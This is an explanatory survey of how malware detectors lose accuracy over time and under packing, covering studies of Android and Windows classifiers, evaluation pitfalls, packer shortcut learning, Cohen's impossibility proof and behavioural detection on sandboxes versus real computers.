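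When the harmless and malicious apps come from different periods, a detector can do well just by telling old apps from new ones. If all the malicious apps predate some new Android function, for example, any app in the dataset that uses the function must be harmless. The tools used to build a program can be another accidental clue. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on a collection of Windows files and got an almost perfect AUC of 0.99999. When he held back from training all the harmless programs built with one set of Microsoft development tools, the AUC fell to 0.958 because MalConv had partly learned to recognise the tools. It sent 30% of those programs on for a sandbox run, compared with 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar tools. A classifier that used features of the file's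 structure did much better, with an AUC of 0.9996.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test must be close to the share among apps in real use, although researchers may choose any share for training.

Breaking the last rule can hide nearly all of the decay. When the researchers kept the dates in order but made 90% of the apps malicious in both training and testing, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96. The test had few harmless apps for the detectors to flag wrongly, and training on so much malware had made them more likely to classify apps as malicious. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on a shuffled collection that was 86% malware.

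Most errors in the realistic test were misses. DREBIN detected an average of 48% of malware over the two test years and MaMaDroid only 20%, while about three-quarters of each detector's alarms were correct. MaMaDroid did poorly partly because it flagged too few apps. Training it on a set that was half malware cut its misses from 5,689 to 2,689 and raised its F1 to 0.53, but increased its false alarms from 274 to 4,160.

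### Averaging performance over time

A single F1 score for two years gives no idea of when the detector failed. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculated a score for each month and summarised the curve with a measure they call AUT, for area under time:

AUT = (1/(N−1)) × the sum, for k from 1 to N−1, of (f(k) + f(k+1))/2

Here f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. Each term is the average of two neighbouring months' scores, so AUT is the average height of the curve. For monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the two terms are 0.8 and 0.6, and the AUT is 0.7.

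Over the 24 test months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network using DREBIN's features 0.64. DREBIN did better than the neural network for the first few months and worse afterwards, so the better choice between them depends on how long a detector has to run without an update. MaMaDroid had the lowest AUT of the three, even though its best score in the original publications was the highest.

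AUT is useful for comparing detectors over the same months, but it doesn't show how their scores change from month to month. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 also give 0.7, as do 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The first detector has a bad month and recovers, and the second improves. A defender would treat both very differently from one that is steadily getting worse.

### How a fixed set of weights goes out of date

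DREBIN is simple enough that Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) could trace its decline to particular features in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, using the same 129,728 apps. DREBIN classifies an app as malicious if its total score is zero or more. Over the two test years, the average score of harmless apps stayed negative and almost constant. The average score of malicious apps fell, turning negative after ten months, so that DREBIN would classify the typical malicious app as harmless.

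Because the score is a sum, its rate of change is also a sum, with one term per feature:

contribution of a feature = its weight × the monthly change in the share of malicious apps that have it

If a permission has a weight of +0.5 and the share of malicious apps requesting it falls by two percentage points a month, that decline lowers the average malware score by 0.01 a month. A feature with a negative weight, which DREBIN associates with harmless apps, lowers the score if it becomes more common in malware. Angioni and colleagues found both kinds of feature, and many of those with negative weights were commonly used web addresses that had begun to appear in malicious apps too.

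Roughly 100 of the 465,608 features caused most of the decline. DREBIN had put heavy weight on a small number of features that worked in 2014 but soon stopped working. The neural network may have lasted longer with the same inputs because it can combine features in ways that depend less on any one of them, though Pendlebury and colleagues offer this only as a likely explanation.

### Twelve years of Android apps

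For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,008,381 apps from AndroZoo, dated 2013 to 2025 with none from 2015. Of these, 369,906 were malicious. They described each app using the same kinds of features as DREBIN and trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for a baseline test. They then tested the detectors on each later year in the dataset without updating them.

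LightGBM, a classifier built from many decision trees, had the following results. Figures after ± signs are standard deviations across years and repeated runs.

| Test data | Miss rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% ± 0.3 | 2.7% ± 0.5 | 0.97 ± 0.00 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% ± 30.8 | 1.9% ± 1.0 | 0.59 ± 0.28 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% ± 23.0 | 1.3% ± 1.0 | 0.47 ± 0.27 |

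The other three detectors missed between 64% and 70% of malware in the last period, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. The 1.7% at the start makes detection look somewhat better than it was, because the apps from the end of 2013 are older than all the training apps from 2014.

The spread between years matters as much as the averages. The middle row covers only two years, so a standard deviation of 31 points around a mean of 51% suggests that the detector missed roughly a fifth of the malware in one year and four-fifths in the other. Haque and colleagues do report a sharp drop in performance between 2016 and 2017. Scores rose again in 2019 and stayed higher until 2022.

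Faulty labels could also explain why scores fall on later malware. To check, the researchers made ten versions of the dataset, each containing only malware that an exact number of antivirus products had flagged, from four in the first version to 13 in the last. Scores fell steeply after the training period in every version, so borderline labels are unlikely to be the main cause.

The false positive rate fell by half over the same years. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps change less than malicious ones. But Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, compared each later year with 2013 in a similar dataset and found that the features of harmless apps had shifted more than those of malicious apps. The false positive rate could still fall if harmless apps changed a great deal without coming to resemble the malware of 2013. The detector had learned what that malware looked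 like, and fewer apps of any kind matched it as the years passed. A low false positive rate therefore doesn't show that an old detector still works. This kind of failure is awkward for an antivirus company because customers complain about false alarms but rarely notice missed malware.

The neural network in the same test missed 64% of the malware from 2018–2025 but had an AUC of 0.84 for that period. It still tended to score malicious apps above harmless ones, but most of the malicious apps scored below the detection threshold. Lowering the threshold might therefore recover some of the lost detections, but with more false alarms, as with MaMaDroid.

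### Why F1 is hard to compare across years

Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps in every year but could not find enough recent malware that met their threshold of four products. Malicious apps made up 48% of the total in 2022 and 1.6% in 2024. In 2025, only 23 of the 44,663 apps were malicious.

F1 depends on that share as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector always catches 36% of malware and wrongly flags 1.3% of harmless apps, which are LightGBM's averages for 2018–2025. With the number of apps in three of those years, its results would be:

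| Year | Malicious apps | Harmless apps | Share of alarms correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41,648 | 44,768 | 96% | 0.52 |
| 2024 | 794 | 47,633 | 32% | 0.34 |
| 2025 | 23 | 44,640 | 1% | 0.03 |

The detector is exactly as good in 2025 as in 2022, yet its F1 has fallen almost to zero. Haque and colleagues report a sharp decline in F1 from 2023 to 2024 and treat it as a sign of drift. Some of the decline must come from the drop in malware's share of the data, from 15% to 1.6% between those two years.

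Miss rates do not have this problem, but those for the final years are based on very few apps. The 2025 rate is based on only 23, so a single app changes it by over four percentage points. The averages also weight each year equally, so those 23 apps count as much as the 41,648 from 2022.

### Other Android datasets

Haque and colleagues also ran the same detectors on API Graph, an older dataset with apps from 2012 to 2018, training only on those from 2012. LightGBM missed 22% of malware in 2013, 48% in 2014 and an average of 45% from 2015 to 2018, with a standard deviation of only six points. Its miss rate therefore did most of its rising within two years and then levelled off. The 22% is much higher than the 1.7% in the larger dataset, but here every app in the baseline test was newer than the training data.

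Kamol and colleagues built a dataset of 858,859 apps from the same years as Haque and colleagues' dataset. It describes each app by its static features, records of what it did in a sandbox, and a map of which functions call which. The researchers trained detectors only on apps from 2013. With static features, LightGBM had an F1 of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016–2017 and 0.36 on those from 2018–2025. With sandbox records, the scores were lower, at 0.85, 0.35 and 0.25.

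Combining the three descriptions raised the score for 2018–2025 to 0.48. But Kamol and colleagues report the best combination for each detector and period. A defender could identify that combination only afterwards, so would probably gain less. Their yearly mixes are as uneven as in the other dataset, and the same caution about F1 applies. They found that some detectors did better on 2018–2025 than on 2016–2017, and conclude that the loss is "not strictly monotonic" with time.

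In a separate test, they trained one detector on each description and measured how often the three agreed, using a statistic that is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The statistic fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero by 2024. Growing disagreement could show a defender that a detector is out of date before anyone has labelled the new files.

Some newer systems seem to avoid the problem. *Moirae* (2026) describes AI agents that examine an app without training on labelled samples. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, although their detection rate fell to about 77% in 2021. *MARD* (2026), which also uses AI agents, reports F1 scores above 84% for the same five years. However, a time-ordered test of such a system is fair only if the underlying AI model was trained before the apps were released. The training data of a model trained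 on the web in 2024 or later could include descriptions of the malware in these tests. Testing these systems on malware released after their models were trained would show whether they avoid the problem.

### Windows malware and change within families

Nearly all of these figures come from Android, where researchers have a large archive of apps with known dates. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the earlier study with 259,230 apps up to 2018, adds case studies of Windows programs and PDF files. It describes drift in both as less pronounced than on Android.

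Windows classifiers can still lose much of their accuracy when naming a file's malware family. *A Comprehensive Study on Learning-Based PE Malware Family Classification Methods* (2021) tested six of them before and after drift. Their accuracy started between 74% and 85% and fell by 24 to 64 percentage points. These losses do not carry over to detection, because a file assigned to the wrong malware family is still classified as malware.

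A detector can become less accurate because new malware families appear or because old ones change. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, studied change within the six largest families in the EMBER2024 dataset. They divided the data into two-month periods, trained small decision trees to tell each family from harmless files in one period, and tested them on the next, so the test files were never more than a few months newer than the training files.

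For four families (xmrig, berbew, expiro and cosmu), accuracy settled at around 98%. For wacatac it dropped to 60% in the middle of the year, which is not much better than guessing if the two classes are similar in size. The trees used only ten of the dataset's 2,568 features, so a full-sized detector might have done better. Antivirus vendors may also use the name wacatac for a mixture of unrelated programs, in which case the drop would reflect a change in the mixture. A 2012 study by Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, summarised by Kalný and colleagues, found no significant drift within the families it examined, but it covered only a few families and used only static features.

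Haque and colleagues found a similar division on Android. Only ten families appeared in every year of their dataset up to 2024. Most kept much the same features throughout, but three (umpay, fakeapp and dnotua) changed abruptly around 2017 and 2018. Families evidently change at very different rates, and many change slowly.

### Commercial products with frozen signatures

Two testing organisations, AV-Comparatives and Virus Bulletin, used to stop updating commercial antivirus products on a set date and then test them on malware that appeared later. AV-Comparatives called these retrospective tests, and Virus Bulletin ran them as the proactive half of its "reactive and proactive" tests.

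These tests suited products that stored most of their detection data on the user's machine and received new signatures periodically. A product such as Defender now checks suspicious files with the vendor's servers, as it did with Bad Rabbit, so freezing the local copy would disable part of its protection. A frozen product's score also understates the protection that a regularly updated one provides. The score is better evidence of how well signatures and heuristics handle programs the vendor had never seen, which is what the academic tests measure for classifiers.

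### A steady rate or a series of steps

The figures from Haque and colleagues do not fit a steady rate of decline that a defender could measure once and use to schedule updates. LightGBM's detection rate fell from 98% to about 49% in roughly two years. If it had kept halving every two years, it would have averaged around 12% over 2018–2025, but the actual average was 36%. On API Graph, the detection rate stopped falling.

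The timing of the losses also differs between studies. In *Moirae*, the detector CL-Malware, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% accuracy in 2017 to 62% in 2021. *MARD* reports 71% for the same detector in 2021. It places the steep decline of detectors with fixed features in 2019, the year scores recovered in the study by Haque and colleagues. The gap between the two 2021 results for CL-Malware shows how much accuracy depends on which apps the researchers collect.

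Changes in the mix of families explain part of this pattern. Kamol and colleagues list yearly numbers for the ten largest families in their dataset. Nine were already common in 2013 or 2014, and the tenth, dnotua, arrived later. The last column below gives the nine early families' combined share of each year's malware.

| Year | dowgin | kuguo | smsreg | dnotua | Nine early families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
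| 2013 | 6,839 | 5,295 | 1,041 | 2 | 73% |
| 2014 | 11,824 | 3,304 | 1,358 | 5 | 74% |
| 2016 | 2,259 | 4,025 | 1,089 | 35 | 53% |
| 2017 | 32 | 3 | 67 | 3,547 | 10% |
| 2018 | 17 | 8 | 142 | 5,053 | 6% |
| 2019 | 980 | 679 | 5,069 | 451 | 24% |

Between 2016 and 2017, most of the malware that a detector trained in 2013 would recognize disappeared from the data, and a large new family replaced it. Using the same archive, Haque and colleagues found that scores dropped most sharply between those two years and improved in 2019, when several old families returned.

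The detectors' performance did not always follow the nine early families' share of malware. By 2021 that share had fallen to 5%, yet the detectors still did better than in 2018. Family names also cover less of the data over time. In the dataset by Haque and colleagues, the share of malicious apps that AVClass2 could not group with any others rose from 3% in 2013 to 66% in 2020. The counts include only what AndroZoo collected, so a family that disappears from the archive may still be infecting phones.

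Other evidence suggests a more gradual loss. The average malware score that Angioni and colleagues tracked fell gradually over many months. Kalný and colleagues compared changes in their decision trees with later losses of accuracy and found a much weaker connection over two-week periods than over two-month ones. They concluded that drift builds up slowly. But two-week samples are smaller and noisier, which would weaken the connection however quickly drift occurred. The average score would also fall gradually if new families arrived at different times. For example, if old families always score +1 and new ones always score −1, the average falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the new families' share grows from zero to half, even though no family's score changes.

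Measuring each family's share of the errors would help separate the two causes. Chow and colleagues did something like this for Android in a 2023 study that Kalný and colleagues summarise. They compared an old detector's verdicts with those of detectors trained on part of the later data to find which families contributed most to the drift. Harmless apps had very little effect on performance.

The loss also depends on how much of the malware comes from new families. Suppose a detector catches 98% of files from families it was trained on and 70% of files from new ones. If new families make up a tenth of the malware, it catches about 95% overall. If they make up four-fifths, it catches about 76%. A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to its miss rate unless one also knows how much of the current malware comes from families it was trained on.

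## Controlled experiments on packed and obfuscated programs

A malicious file can also look new when the program inside it is old. Obfuscation makes a program harder to read or analyse without changing what it does, and packing is a common form of it. Researchers can therefore test a detector by packing a program they know to be harmless or malicious and checking whether the detector classifies it differently.

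### What a packer changes

*Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Given-Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes how packers usually work. The packer stores the compressed or encrypted program in a new file, along with a small routine called a stub, which restores the program in memory when a user opens the file. A static classifier receives the stub and a block of nearly random bytes in place of the program's instructions. The list of functions imported from Windows is often shorter too.

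Packing often leaves other parts of the file intact. Windows needs a valid header to load the program, and many packers keep resources such as version details. Some also keep the Rich header, a record of the tools used to build the program.

Honest developers pack software to shrink downloads, protect their code from copying, prevent licence abuse and, in games, make cheating harder. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) examined three years of files from one security vendor's customers and found packing in 75% of malicious programs and up to 50% of harmless ones. They also cite a study of 3 million downloads from 2014, in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones used known packers. At those rates, finding a known packer multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by only 58/54, or about 1.07.

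Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues quote a figure that 92% of packed programs hide harmful behaviour, but that share depends on what proportion of the collection is malware. When packing multiplies the odds that a program is malicious by 1.07, the share reaches 92% only if more than nine in ten of all the programs, packed or not, are malicious.

### Learning the packer instead of the program

Aghakhani and colleagues assembled 50,724 Windows programs that were circulating in 2017: 4,396 harmless and unpacked, 12,647 harmless and packed, and 33,681 malicious and packed. They then packed the same programs again with nine widely used packers, producing more than 290,000 copies whose packer they knew for certain. About 95% of the copies behaved like the originals. The researchers described each file with 56,543 static features and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes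 of many decision trees.

In one test, every harmless training file was unpacked and every malicious one was packed. The classifier then flagged 2.6% of new unpacked harmless files and 23.4% of packed harmless ones. In training, it could label every file correctly by treating packed files as malicious.

The shortcut was even stronger when the malicious training files came from the nine known packers. The classifier then flagged 99.8% of harmless files packed with those packers. This rate fell to 16.0% as the researchers replaced unpacked harmless training files with packed ones. But training on too many packed files can cause false alarms on unpacked ones. In a similar test on the files from circulation, a classifier trained only on packed files flagged 16.2% of unpacked harmless files, up from 3.2%.

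A classifier can also learn to associate some packers with harmless files and others with malicious ones. Aghakhani and colleagues trained one on harmless files packed with four packers and malicious files packed with the other five, then swapped the packers for the test. Because the classifier was recognising the packer, its accuracy was only 0.01% to 12.57%, depending on how they divided the packers. Guessing would be expected to give 50%.

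Adding packed harmless files does not force a classifier to learn what programs do, either. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, used the same 50,724 programs to build six training mixes, with the packed share of harmless files rising from zero to 100%. They approximated each trained classifier with a small decision tree and checked the tree's most important features by hand.

When none of the harmless files were packed, the top feature in four of five runs was a byte sequence left by a Microsoft compiler. It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files and fewer than 400 of the 4,396 malicious ones, since packing usually hides it. When the researchers added packed harmless files, the classifier relied mainly on bytes from digital certificates. In one run, the most important of these sequences appeared in 63% of harmless files and 4% of malicious ones. The classifier still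 relied mainly on certificates when every file was packed. Mohammed and Zhang judged that at most about 15% of the important features reflected malicious behaviour.

A small tree can use only a few features, so it may make the full classifier seem to rely on fewer features than it did. A certificate is also reasonable evidence, because it can identify a program's publisher. But it doesn't show what the program does, and Aghakhani and colleagues point out that valid signatures helped malware such as Stuxnet get past antivirus products.

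### Why known packers are easier

If researchers pack all the harmless and malicious files with the same packer, the packer's presence no longer helps a classifier tell them apart. Aghakhani and colleagues ran this test for each of the nine packers and still got fairly low error rates, because enough of the original file survived packing to separate the two groups. For one packer, a classifier using only the Rich header was 89% accurate.

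These clues may not carry over to another packer, and could even give the wrong answer. The amount of initialised data, a size recorded in the file header, was the most useful header feature for eight of the nine packers. Malicious files tended to have more of it than harmless ones with five packers, but less with three others.

The table shows what happened when the packers in the test differed from those in training. Ranges cover the results for individual packers.

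| Training files | Test files | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known packer | Same packer | 3.5–9.9% | 2.7–8.9% |
| Eight known packers | The ninth | 5.2–83.1% | 2.0–4.5% |
| Files from circulation | Each of the nine known packers | 43.4–100% | 0–1.7% |
| Nine known packers | Packed files from circulation | 7.3% | 41.8% |

In the second row, six of the withheld packers gave false positive rates below 18%, while the other three gave 44%, 47% and 83%. The classifier relied heavily on traces of CAB archives, a Microsoft format for bundling files, which appeared in about 39% of the original harmless programs and 4% of the malicious ones. For two of the three packers with high rates, the researchers managed to pack few programs containing these archives. The third packer removed version details that the classifier also used. Without these signs of harmless software,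 the classifier tended to label programs malicious.

The last row shows the opposite error. The classifier missed about 42% of malicious files from circulation, even though it had trained on nine packers. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to malware developers' preference for custom packers. However, every malicious program in the collection was packed before the researchers packed it again, compared with about three-quarters of the harmless ones, so some of what the classifier learned may have been traces of this earlier packing.

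In the most extreme test, the researchers encrypted each whole program. A classifier trained and tested on these files was still 73% accurate, but mainly because the harmless programs were larger, and encryption does not hide size. When the researchers removed the features for size and entropy and chose the other features from a balanced set of encrypted files, accuracy fell to 50%. A static classifier can learn nothing useful from a fully encrypted file, which is one reason antivirus companies also run suspect programs.

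### Antivirus products and one common packer

In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues tested two machine-learning detectors and four commercial antivirus products on about 80,000 files, half of them malicious. One detector used short byte sequences called n-grams, and the other was MalConv, the neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The researchers left out antivirus products advertised as mainly based on machine learning. After scanning the files, they packed them with UPX, a popular packer, and scanned them again.

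| Detector | Detection rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| N-grams | 98.7% → 95.0% | 7.9% → 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% → 92.2% | 9.3% → 31.9% |
| Product 1 | 99.5% → 60.8% | 5.7% → 3.0% |
| Product 2 | 64.9% → 56.5% | 0.6% → 0.7% |
| Product 3 | 80.5% → 57.6% | 1.5% → 0.9% |
| Product 4 | 91.9% → 95.2% | 6.2% → 6.6% |

Packing mostly made the machine-learning detectors raise false alarms and the commercial products miss malware. Fleshman and colleagues think the false alarms came from training data in which most packed files were malicious. The two detectors' detection rates also fell slightly, so they were not just flagging every packed file. Three of the products missed more malware, probably because packing hid the patterns that their signatures match. The fourth did slightly better after packing, which suggests that it could unpack UPX files before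 checking them.

Aghakhani and colleagues got very different results from six commercial engines described as using machine learning on static features. In February 2019, they submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files for each packer to VirusTotal. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files. For every combination of engine and packer, the rates for harmless and malicious files differed by less than two percentage points. An alarm from one of these engines was therefore almost no evidence that a packed file was malicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of a deliberate rule against packed files, but users would get the same false alarms either way.

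Such alarms can also contaminate later training data. When Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with a commercial packer, more than ten products on VirusTotal flagged 564 of them. EMBER2024 labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, so that rule could label harmless packed programs as malware. A classifier trained on those labels would learn the same mistake, and a test using the same labels would count the mistake as correct.

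### A commercial feed with little effect from packing

*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) found much less cause for concern. Its dataset contained 67,000 malicious files from VirusTotal's commercial feed, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 harmless files from a software repository. A random forest trained on static features had an F1 score of 0.957.

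The packing rate of a malware family had almost no linear relationship with the classifier's accuracy on that family. The correlation was 0.015, whereas a negative correlation would be expected if packing made malware harder to recognise. Byte n-grams accounted for 62% of feature importance for packed files, compared with 49% for unpacked files, while sequences of program instructions accounted for 8%, compared with 23%. This fits with packers hiding the code but leaving recognisable bytes elsewhere in the file.

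The mix of packers helps explain why these results differ from those of the more worrying experiments. The researchers identified a packer or similar tool in 22% of the malware, and UPX alone appeared in 14%. They also divided the files at random, so the classifier could train on files packed with the same tools as the test files. Aghakhani and colleagues likewise found low error rates when a packer appeared in both training and testing. Their miss rate reached 42% only when they tested on malware whose packers the classifier might not have seen in training.

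The true packing rate was probably well above 22%, because Dambra and colleagues identified packers by their signatures and could not recognise most custom ones. In the collection used by Aghakhani and colleagues, all 33,681 malicious files were packed, but signature tools named a packer for only 7,582 of them, or about 23%. Many families that Dambra and colleagues counted as mostly unpacked may therefore have used packers that their tools missed, which would weaken any correlation. Such tools also need checking because their errors can make later malware classification less accurate, as *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026) found.

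The correlation also cannot show whether the classifier learned the shortcut "packed means malicious", because it uses accuracy on malware alone. A classifier that flagged every packed file would catch all the packed malware, so heavily packed families would get excellent scores. The error would appear only in false alarms on packed harmless files, which Dambra and colleagues did not report separately. Their finding is good evidence that common packers need not hide malware from a classifier trained on similar files, but it does not show how often the classifier flags packed harmless software.

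### Why no virus detector can be perfect

Better training data can reduce these errors, but no detector can be right about every possible program. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved this for viruses, which he defined as programs that can infect others by inserting a possibly altered copy of themselves.

Suppose a detector, D, could correctly classify every program as a virus or harmless. Someone could then write a program, P, that runs D on P and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D classifies P as a virus, P infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D classifies P as harmless, P infects other programs, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so it can't classify every program correctly.

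Cohen used a similar argument to prove that no procedure can always decide whether two versions of a program are equivalent. An analyst faces a practical form of that problem when comparing a packed file with a suspected original.

The proof requires only one program that D gets wrong, so it sets no minimum error rate for the programs people actually use. Evans (2017) explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector can still be right nearly all the time. If it always gives an answer, it must make some false alarms or miss some viruses, and vendors have to balance the two. Cohen himself suggested accepting both kinds of error to catch many viruses. The 23.4% false positive rate on packed harmless files came instead from an unbalanced training set, which developers can correct.

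### Testing for a similar shortcut with AI authorship

The packing experiments show that a detector can learn to recognize packing instead of malicious behavior and still score well on data like its training set. Similarly, a scam detector could learn to recognize AI-written text instead of scams if AI had written most of the scams in its training data and people had written most of the honest emails.

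To test for this, researchers could take honest emails and scams written by people and have a model rewrite both. Readers would check that each email still made the same request. A detector that recognises fraud should flag about the same share of each group before and after rewriting. If it relies on AI authorship, it will flag many more of the honest emails after rewriting. Testing only scams would not reveal this reliance, because it could raise the detection rate. The clearest sign would be nearly equal flag rates for rewritten honest emails and rewritten scams, like those of the six commercial engines on packed files.

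Rewriting an email with a model is a less precise intervention than packing a program. The model might remove a suspicious detail from a scam or add pressure to an honest request, which would justify a different verdict from the detector. Researchers could also have people rewrite the same emails to help separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of rewriting in general.

They could then add AI-written honest emails to the training data and repeat the test. A large fall in false alarms would suggest that the original imbalance caused the problem. The test should use some generators that were absent from training, including fine-tuned models, whose surface style may differ from the original models'. Otherwise, the detector might only have learned which generators usually write honest emails, much as a malware classifier can learn which packers are usually used on harmless programs.

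Such a shortcut would cause more false alarms as honest people used AI more. Suppose a scam detector wrongly flagged 2.6% of honest emails written by people and 23.4% of those written by AI, the rates Aghakhani and colleagues found for unpacked and packed harmless files. If AI wrote 10% of honest emails, the detector would flag 4.7% of all honest emails. If AI wrote 60%, it would flag 15.1%, even though neither the detector nor the scams had changed.

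## Behavioural detectors in the laboratory and on real computers

Packing changes a program's file, but the program still has to act to do harm. Ransomware has to encrypt the victim's files, and a program that steals passwords has to read them and send them somewhere. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes behaviour a more durable clue than appearance. A routine update can change a malware file's size or bytes by accident, but inventing a new way to hide files or survive a restart takes real work.

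To test the idea, they collected sandbox reports on about 91,000 Windows programs and sorted them by the month each program first appeared, up to September 2020. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the reports on 4,307 malicious programs from the first month and wrote 13,998 rules, each describing a suspicious behaviour. The researchers discarded any rule that flagged any of that month's 7,006 harmless programs, which left 8,648. They applied these rules to the next twelve months without updating them. When only a few rules matched a program, Gemini decided whether it was malicious. The table compares the miss rates with those of a static classifier trained on the same first month.

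| Month | Known families: rules | Known families: static | New families: rules | New families: static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 24.1% | 50.3% |
| March 2020 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 23.8% | 24.4% |
| July 2020 | 6.9% | 11.1% | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| September 2020 | 3.4% | 15.3% | 16.8% | 27.0% |

On known families, the static classifier missed less malware than the rules for eight months and then got much worse, while the rules missed between 3% and 7% all year. On new families, the rules missed less malware in eleven of the twelve months. But they raised false alarms on 0.24% of harmless programs, compared with 0.10% for the classifier.

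Some of the "new" families may be old ones under other names. In an example from Saul and colleagues, the static classifier missed a Fynloski file, but the rules detected it because it behaved like DarkKomet and two other families from the training month. AVClass2 treats Fynloski as another name for DarkKomet, so the rules may have detected a later version of a family they already covered.

Gemini's training data may have covered this malware, so the researchers repeated the process with malware first seen in 2026. The rules caught 93.9% of 589 programs, almost the same as before. The researchers had no harmless programs from 2026, so this check could not measure false alarms.

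Most of the malware that the rules missed left very little in its sandbox report because it either crashed or detected the sandbox and did nothing. *Moirae* attributes its lower detection rate in 2021 to a similar problem, malicious behaviour that never started during the analysis. The rules also had the advantage of being trained and tested on reports from the same seven sandboxes, whereas an antivirus product has to judge a program by what it does on someone's computer.

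### What an execution trace records

An execution trace lists the actions a program takes while it runs, with details such as the name and folder of each file it creates. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *When malware changed its mind*, studied 7.6 million traces that an antivirus product recorded on 5.4 million Windows computers in 2018. The average trace had 150 actions, 39 of which created files. Others changed the registry (where Windows keeps its settings), started another program, or created a mutex (a named lock that programs use to coordinate).

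The users had started the programs themselves, so the infections were not staged. The product recorded only the programs that its earlier stages could not classify. The researchers identified the malicious ones by looking up their hashes on VirusTotal the following year.

### Detection rates on real computers

Kaya and colleagues used this collection to test behavioural detectors. Their version has about a million traces from roughly 26,000 programs, some 900 of them malicious, recorded between January and July 2018. They also obtained traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes, one Chinese and one American. They kept only the types of action that all three sources record. They trained the detectors on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

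They tested three published designs, setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless programs. Because one program could have hundreds of traces from different computers, they picked one trace at random from the program's first day, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The table gives the best results among the three designs.

| Training traces | Test traces | Detection rate | With the researchers' remedies |
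|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% | not reported |
| Sandbox | Real computers | about 17% | about 22% |
| Real computers | Real computers | about 49% | about 52% |

Random guessing would catch 1% of malicious programs, so even the sandbox-trained detectors had learned something useful. But a vendor relying on the 95% figure would expect to miss one in twenty and would actually miss about five in six.

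The 17% overstates what a developer with only sandbox traces could achieve. The researchers had too few malicious endpoint programs to set some aside for choosing between versions of a detector, so they averaged the 20 versions that did best on the test data, which such a developer could not do. When they instead chose versions by their scores on the Chinese sandbox, where those versions had also trained, the best design caught only 11% of the malware on real computers.

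Concept drift usually builds up over months, but this loss appeared as soon as the detectors moved to real computers. Kaya and colleagues tried a standard remedy for drift, which rejects unfamiliar traces and classifies only the rest. At a setting that rejected 15% of ordinary sandbox traces, it rejected 68% of the malicious endpoint traces and 46% of the harmless ones. The detection rate on the remaining traces was still only about 26%.

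### Hard cases at the end of the chain

Part of the loss occurs because behavioural detection comes last in the antivirus chain and receives only the harder files. To isolate this effect, Kaya and colleagues kept the sandbox traces but changed the mix of malware families to match that on real computers. The detection rate fell from 93% to 63%.

Malware with no recognisable family name made up 24% of the malicious programs in the endpoint test, compared with 5% in the sandbox test. Detectors caught only 38% of such programs even in the sandbox.

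Some harmless programs were also hard to classify. Almost 8% of those in the endpoint test came from Microsoft, and nearly all of these were updates to Defender, which make sensitive changes to a computer. One detector gave them an average malware score of 37%, about two and a half times the average for harmless programs. When they were the only harmless programs in the test, the detector's AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.626.

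Many studies would have left out the programs that are hardest to classify because antivirus products disagree about them. Kaya and colleagues counted a program as borderline if between one and 19 products on VirusTotal flagged it, and 28% of the endpoint test set was borderline. Discarding these programs raised the endpoint-trained detector's score from 49.5% to 66.9%. This gain was much larger than any of their remedies produced, but leaving programs out of a test does not protect users from them.

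### Why the same program behaves differently

Avllazagaj and colleagues measured how much the same program's behaviour varies between computers. For each program, they counted the actions in each trace and took the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The median difference was 59 actions for malicious programs and eight for harmless ones. For file creations alone, the medians were about 34 and two.

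For example, when the worm Ramnit runs without administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7, it tries to obtain them by a method that creates many mutexes. On other computers it skips this step. An analyst who wrote a rule based on Ramnit's behaviour in a Windows 7 sandbox might treat the mutexes as typical of the worm, and the rule would then miss it on most other machines.

Harmless programs also vary, but more predictably. They often use different file names on different computers but keep the same names on each computer from week to week, whereas at least half of the malicious programs did not reuse their file names.

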